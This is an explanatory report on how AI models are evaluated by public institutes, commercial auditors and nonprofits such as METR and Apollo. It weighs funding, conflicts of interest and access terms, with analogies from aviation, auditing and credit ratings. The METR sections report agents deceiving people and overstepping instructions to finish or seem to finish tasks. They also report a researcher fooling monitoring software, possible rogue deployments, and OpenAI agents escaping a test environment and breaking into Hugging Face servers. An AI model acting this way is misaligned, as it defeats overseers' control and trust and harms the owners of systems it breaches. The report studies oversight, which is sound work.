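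Its publications are mostly guidance for companies, such as codes of practice. In late August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Some questions concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

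By late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urged the EU to follow up such questions with evaluations and, if necessary, with fines or removal from the market. Its signatories point out that the law's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify those claims. It can fine a developer for a careless answer only if somebody can tell that the answer is wrong.

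### Pay, hiring and speed

The EU AI Office has struggled to hire people with the necessary expertise. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that its job advertisements in autumn 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance nationalities. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people. Even with the 40 new posts, they would have about 110.

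Britain was better at hiring. By August 2025 its institute had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. It paid more than the civil service usually does and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Higher pay can explain only part of the difference, because the institute also had more money and no law to enforce. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

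Public bodies can work quickly once they have the staff. The British institute designs its tests, gets them approved and outlines its report before it receives a model, so it can start testing at once. But this preparation helps only with dangers the testers expected. If a model does something new, they have to invent a test while the developer waits to release the model.

### Access and political control

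Voluntary access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's work. In September 2026 the British institute wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The same month, news reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

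In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then sell it elsewhere first. The EU can threaten to close a much larger market, though it has to consider how the American government will react. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences.

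A government can redirect its own evaluators, as the American centre shows. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's main tasks stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw a bigger change. The old institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society as well as companies, while the new one would serve as industry's contact point and defend American interests abroad. She feared that work on bias and discrimination, already a low priority, would disappear.

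The events of 2026 damaged CAISI more than its new name did. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop secret tests of models' cyber abilities. Within about a week, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. They also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

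A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, which is a good reason to keep some results secret. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted this in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because other researchers build on its work.

The centre still made some of its work public. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people thought closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that officials would tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. If the findings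 stay secret, the public cannot tell which group is right, and public provision loses much of its advantage in accountability.

### Governments that promote and buy AI

A government that tests AI usually also wants its country's AI companies to succeed. The American centre's mandate is both to test American models and to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Its staff may find it awkward to announce that a leading American model is less safe than a Chinese one.

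The EU AI Office has a similar mixture of duties. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One handles compliance and another handles safety, while others support research, innovation and the use of AI in health care. Dividing the duties among units gives some protection, but all the units belong to the same office.

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so its institute mostly tests foreign companies' models and has less reason to protect them. But the government also wants those companies' help. Its October 2026 Budget included £165 million for protection against biological threats, along with up to £200 million in credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also set aside £140 million for "Sovereign AI", including investment in AI companies and research contracts for British firms, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. A minister who relies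 on OpenAI for biological defence might hesitate to publish an embarrassing report about the company's latest model.

The technology industry often supports public evaluators. techUK, a trade association, had asked for the extra money for the British institute, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. Companies may value competent testers who find faults before release, or they may prefer a friendly institute with no powers to a regulator with many, and their support alone does not show which.

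### The Boeing 737 MAX

A public body with strong legal powers can still provide poor oversight if it leaves the checking to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft may carry passengers, and Stein and colleagues rank civil aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved. Yet the FAA has long let selected employees of aircraft makers do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were in this scheme, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen people.

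The MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

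A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. The employees who checked the aircraft for the FAA worked for Boeing and depended on it for their careers. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

More staff would have helped the FAA, but the case is also partly about regulatory capture. Congress had encouraged the agency to delegate, and the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

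An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. If the AI Office had to judge several new models in a month, its staff might accept the developers' own test results because they had no time to run other tests. AI evaluators also have much less to check a developer's claims against than aviation authorities did, who had decades of crash investigations and detailed engineering standards.

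### Possible remedies

Funding should be the easiest problem to solve. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for public institutes through a mix of taxes and industry fees. Going by the Associated Press's comparison, the British institute costs roughly $80 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the $40 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in August 2026. If the law required every large developer to pay a set fee, no company could punish the institute by withholding money. But the fee would not help much if civil service rules still capped salaries.

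Britain's experience suggests that special pay scales help a government recruit staff. They cannot match the highest salaries in the industry, but they can narrow the gap enough to attract people who also want to do public work, particularly if the government hires quickly and accepts foreign applicants.

Secondments, in which specialists work for the government for a year or two and then return to their employers, are quicker still. But they revive some of the Boeing problem, because a specialist on loan from a developer expects to go back to working for it. Borrowing from universities or other regulators would be safer, as long as the specialists have no financial ties to the companies they examine. The EU's panel of 60 independent scientists gives the AI Office a pool of such specialists. Part-time advisers still need full-time staff to prepare the tests and follow up the results.

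A law that made an institute independent would protect it from sudden political interference. It could set out the institute's tasks, give it a right of access, and prevent ministers from dismissing its director without cause. White House officials were able to halt CAISI's reports with an instruction partly because no law required CAISI to publish them. Congress could still cut an independent institute's budget, but it would have to do so in public.

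Legal powers alone do not make a government body independent. The EU's AI Office has statutory powers, but it belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European industry and negotiates with Washington. One remedy is to separate regulation from promotion, as Congress did in 1974. It broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new agency.

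A duty to publish would have to exempt information that needs to stay secret. An institute could report which version of a model it tested, for how long, with what access, and whether it found a serious danger, while withholding the test questions and attack methods. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the withheld material.

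## What do commercial auditors add, and when do they fail?

A company can often get evaluators faster than a government can, because it can buy another company. In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI business with about 400 staff, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty had several times as many people as the EU AI Office's compliance and safety units. Some of its business is unrelated to evaluation, but by September Faculty was leading a project to test Anthropic's models.

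### What firms can offer

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the project on 18 September. The work includes red teaming, testing safeguards and checking whether the models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year each, about two and a half times what the British institute costs. Either company could lower these expectations in a bad year.

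Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture has offices in dozens of countries, so it could examine how a bank in Singapore and a hospital in Spain use the same model, which a national institute would find difficult.

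Small firms can grow quickly too. Vals AI, which started in 2024, writes tests of whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and keeps the questions secret. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), reported that revenue had grown to eight times its total for 2025 and that the number of customers had doubled. Vals had eight employees at the start of the year, 25 at the time of the funding round (Inc. Russia) and roughly 30 by October (CNBC, 2026).

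LMArena instead ranks models by the votes of members of the public, who compare the models' answers. When it raised $150 million in January 2026, LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Its paid service for developers and other businesses reached annualised sales of over $30 million within four months of launch.

Firms can also save governments some money. In February 2025 the American AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI, a company that supplied developers with training data, to help design tests and to run them. A developer could take the tests once and share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive, and probably wouldn't meet demand.

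This is a good case for using firms, but evaluators can also grow without investors' money. METR, a nonprofit, got commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than Vals raised. And Vals and LMArena grew mostly by measuring how useful models are. A law firm that picks a model because of its high score will soon notice if the model is bad at contracts, and can stop trusting the score. Hart and colleagues would expect competition to work fairly well in a market like that. But the law firm would never learn from its daily work whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent.

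### How payment can affect a finding

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should come from a common pool or from governments in the long term, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Being paid by the developer can influence even an evaluator that doesn't intend to cheat.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of £400,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years (the figures are invented). It finds that the safeguards on a new model fail too often. If it says so bluntly, it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will hire someone else, which makes the average loss £1 million. If it plays the problem down, there is a 2 per cent chance that the truth will come out and cost it £20 million in lost customers and damages, an average loss of £400,000. The evaluator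 therefore expects to lose less money by playing the problem down.

If the evaluator also earns £1 million a year from advising the developer on other matters, a blunt report puts £1.4 million a year at risk and costs the evaluator £3.5 million on average. Honesty would then be more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeded 17.5 per cent.

Probably few evaluators make this calculation deliberately. But one who is unsure whether a failure is serious can call it minor, or accept the developer's explanation instead of testing for another week. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial audits that found a systematic bias towards management when auditors have such incentives.

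Developers also pay Vals for testing, which Krishnan compares to a student paying to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison is fair if Vals gives every developer the same questions at the same price and publishes every score. It is less convincing for an open-ended search for dangerous abilities, because the developer can negotiate what the evaluator looks for and for how long.

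### Repeat business and consulting: Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited the American energy company Enron since the 1980s. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether Enron's accounting made it too risky a client. They noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and they kept the client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to how Enron recorded some deals, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

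Enron's fees were only about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose them, but the Houston partner who ran the audit had built his career on Enron. Similarly, Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, could do without Anthropic's fees, but the team at Faculty would feel the loss much more.

The wider evidence on consulting fees is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail.

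Accenture's other business with Anthropic is substantial. In December 2025 the two companies agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model, and to develop products together for banks, health care and governments. Anthropic called this its largest deployment ever. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the evaluator is therefore also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

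Andersen mainly had to fear that Enron would take its business elsewhere. Accenture sells consulting services that rely on Claude, so a report that Claude is unsafe could put off its consulting customers even if Anthropic took the criticism well. When NPR asked Accenture for comment, the firm pointed to press releases that did not mention this conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that the conflict has affected a finding, but the evaluations have barely begun.

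### Choosing a lenient auditor: credit ratings

A developer that can choose its evaluator can get a lenient result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three firms would call a model dangerous if it answered at least 20, 30 and 40 per cent, respectively, of a set of questions about pathogens. If the developer's own tests put the model at 35 per cent, the developer can hire the third firm, the only one that would not call the model dangerous.

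Banks could do something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. They bundled thousands of mortgages into securities, which many investors would buy only if a credit rating agency judged them very safe. The bank chose and paid the agency, and could first ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities rated that highly in 2006, 83 per cent later lost the top rating.

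Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts. They found that a leading credit rating agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a bundle than its model supported. Bundles where this gap was larger were later downgraded more severely.

The agencies' conflicts of interest were part of the problem, but their models also underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

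More competition doesn't necessarily help. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, a smaller agency, gained market share, the two leading agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Firms compete to please whoever chooses them, so if developers choose their own evaluators, having more evaluators to choose from could make evaluations worse.

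Developers can also get a good result from a single evaluator by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, which reflects luck as well as quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and said that any developer could test models before release.

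### Narrow scope: PIP and TÜV Rheinland

PIP was a French company that made breast implants. European law required an outside body to approve its quality controls, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when about 300,000 women in 65 countries had PIP implants.

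TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's employees hid the evidence before inspections. In a patient's case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice noted that the certifier had never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. But the court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Under that ruling, a certifier could do everything normally required and still miss the fraud.

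An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading a developer's safety policies without ever testing its models, or by testing only the model and the dangers that the developer suggests.

OpenAI's first embedded evaluators also have limited assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will study whether selected models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

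OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

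Specialists may do better work on a narrow question than on a broad one. But the public could easily mistake four studies of selected topics for an audit of the whole company. Some of the four specialists are nonprofits, so replacing firms with nonprofits would not solve this problem if the developer still set the terms.

### Laws that require audits of algorithms

A law can require a company to have an audit but still leave it other choices. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat anything lower as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not require an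 employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check what 391 employers had published. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgement. Each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with an embarrassing result might conclude that the law did not apply, which could explain why the published ratios looked so good.

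For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who knew the New York system. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and the companies that made the tools, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law seems to have failed more because employers could avoid audits than because auditors were lenient.

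The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year once the European Commission designates them as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, keep the job for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it. If the auditor finds problems, the company has a month to explain how it will respond.

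The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors had to judge whether platforms had properly assessed broad dangers, such as harm to elections or mental health, that have few agreed measures. Each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor without a better standard may end up checking only whether the platform met those benchmarks.

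The audits may give the European Commission useful leads, but they have not replaced its own investigations. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. Two years later it fined X €120 million, partly because the blue ticks on accounts misled users.

### When a developer owns part of the evaluator

In June 2025, four months after the American government chose Scale AI, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Summer Yue, the research director who had called the government agreement "a landmark step", also went to Meta. Within days, Google, Scale's largest customer, was reportedly planning to take its business elsewhere.

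Meta's shares in Scale reportedly carried no votes, and Scale could promise to keep its customers' secrets. But a rival had no easy way to check that what Scale learned from an unreleased model would never reach Meta. Scale had a conflict of interest even before Meta bought the shares, because it sold training data to the developers whose models it would test. A government could at least write into its contracts that an evaluator loses its role if a developer buys a stake in it.

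Smaller investments raise similar questions. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now examines the models of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led Vals's funding round and took part in LMArena's. It has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, whose models Vals and LMArena test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That rule would not stop a developer or its investors from owning shares in the evaluator.

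### Reputation, liability and professional rules

Commercial auditors can reply that they have a lot to lose from a bad audit, because customers may leave, victims may sue, and a professional body may punish them. In the invented example, the auditor does better by reporting honestly if a bad audit is likely enough to be exposed or the losses from exposure are large enough.

Commercial auditors have some incentive to protect their reputations, because they can lose clients after a failed audit. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examines the Japanese accounting firm ChuoAoyama, which had failed to stop a huge fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Lawsuits against auditors were rare in Japan, so the case shows the effect of reputation almost by itself. About a quarter of the firm's clients left after the government suspended it in 2006.

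But those clients learned of the failure, had other auditors to choose from and wanted investors to trust their accounts. An AI evaluator's mistake may stay hidden for years if nobody misuses the model, and a developer may not mind hiring an evaluator known for leniency. The credit rating agencies' reputations suffered badly in 2008, yet the same agencies still dominate the ratings market.

Liability works when victims can trace their losses to the auditor's mistake, the law gives them a claim, and the auditor can pay. Even then it is slow. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay almost $1.4 billion over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed to pay $864 million in 2017. In the PIP case, German and French courts disagreed about the certifier's responsibility, and a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable only in 2021. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might struggle even to find out which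 model the attackers used. The threat of lawsuits can also encourage auditors to promise and examine less in order to limit what they can be sued for.

Professional rules are most useful when an outsider can easily check whether they are followed. After Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. After PIP, the EU made surprise visits to device makers compulsory. An inspector can find out whether firms followed either rule, but it is much harder to check how much effort an auditor put into searching for an AI model's dangerous abilities.

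AI evaluation has few binding rules of this kind. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

Accenture's freedom to publish is also uncertain. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described three levels of access for evaluators, and that those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR was at the highest level, while Anthropic's other partners had more limited access and publication rights. If Accenture needs Anthropic's permission to publish, outsiders will have little basis for judging its work, and its reputation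 as an evaluator will depend mostly on Anthropic's opinion of it.

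## How independent are nonprofit evaluators?

A nonprofit evaluator has no shareholders who gain when it keeps a developer happy. That seems a good reason to trust it more than a consulting firm, but how much more depends on who the customer is.

### Why people trust nonprofits

Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) gave the standard explanation of why people might trust a nonprofit over a company. A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not hand the surplus to the people who control it. It can pay reasonable salaries and must put the rest into its work. Hansmann argued that this rule is most useful when buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. Someone who pays a relief charity to feed a stranger overseas will probably never learn whether the food arrived. A company could skimp on the food and pay its owners the difference. A charity's managers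 have less to gain from skimping, so donors prefer the charity.

Glaeser and Shleifer's *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001) turned this idea into an economic model. The manager of a nonprofit can enjoy a surplus only as perks, such as a nicer office, which are worth less to her than cash. The invented manager described earlier, as a contractor, spent £50,000 worth of her time to save £100,000 on expert probing. If she ran a nonprofit and a pound's worth of perks was worth 40 pence to her, the saving would be worth only £40,000 to her, less than the time it took, so she would keep the experts. But she would also have less reason to develop a better test. The £60,000 that persuaded her to do so as a contractor would be worth only £24,000 to her in perks, and she would do the work only if she cared about the result for its own sake.

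Research on nursing homes gives the theory some support. *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, all statistically significant differences in quality favoured nonprofit homes, while in only three did they all favour for-profit homes. The remaining studies had less consistent results.

The theory fits AI evaluation well when donors pay, because they are buying tests for the public's benefit and, much like the relief charity's donors, can't easily check the work. It fits badly when a developer pays, because the developer has staff who run similar tests and can judge the work fairly well. The developer may also prefer a shallow search. A ban on paying out profits protects a buyer from a seller who skimps, but it doesn't protect the public when both would rather avoid bad news. A nonprofit that depends on developers'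 fees has salaries to pay and may fear losing a contract as much as any firm does.

### Where the money comes from

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The $71 million that METR announced in August 2026 is in commitments that donors may spread over several years, so it is not METR's yearly income.

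METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for use), which support its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It was once less strict, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post that it was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

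Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for examining AI models, and SecureBio are nonprofits too. American charities of this kind must file yearly tax returns, which anyone can read. The returns show how much a charity earns from services and how much it receives in donations, but the public versions usually leave out donors' names. A return for 2026 may not come out until November 2027.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is harder to classify. It began in 2023 as a project sponsored by a charity, and such projects can later become either charities or companies. Nonprofit status is not always permanent. OpenAI, for example, started as a nonprofit and later took on investors. Whatever its legal form, Apollo Research has a rule that excludes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

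### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents its most ambitious assessment so far, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI.

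METR looked separately at what the agents could do, whether they might try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When they faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish, or to appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

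To test the safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have raised the alarm almost at once if it had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR thought current models would find the software very hard to beat, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems and the software can read that reasoning.

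METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Less than two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were looking for information to help them complete a task, which fits METR's description of agents that overstep limits to finish a job.

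The companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, which was an improvement on METR's usual terms. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval of the text from OpenAI's communications and legal teams because it had received sensitive information.

But any of the four companies could have left the project without METR telling the public, until that company approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers will struggle to tell which of the four was least careful.

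METR criticises developers by name. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate AI research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered too small and badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had. An evaluator can therefore criticise a developer publicly without losing access, but one friendly response is weak evidence of how a developer would react to a finding that delayed a profitable model.

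### METR at Anthropic, and four evaluators at OpenAI

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

The table takes details of Anthropic's terms from Reuters and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and details of OpenAI's terms from Mowshowitz and NPR.

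| Clause | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A topic for each evaluator, agreed in advance |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
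| Internal messages | Systems roughly equal to those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system |
| Payment | None | None for METR; unclear for the others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | After OpenAI's redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

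METR appears in both columns. It has no owners, and its donors and rule on payment are the same in each. The differences in the table come from what each developer was willing to allow.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government inspectors work permanently inside large banks. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

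OpenAI's agreements are narrower, but some cover important questions. A team of six at Apollo Research will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. For the first part of this work, OpenAI will provide unfinished versions of models and records of their training. Apollo has argued that outsiders need such access because tests of a finished model are not enough to show whether it is scheming (secretly working towards its own goals).

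METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had proposed a broader survey. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

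Unusually, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But a problem that left no written trace, such as pressure from a manager to rush a test, could be impossible to report.

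As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past the demand for strict control. The companies also feared that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

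Developers have some reason to be careful. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

### Critics of the two arrangements

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators at OpenAI had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because staff can tell an evaluator what it is missing. Mowshowitz objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

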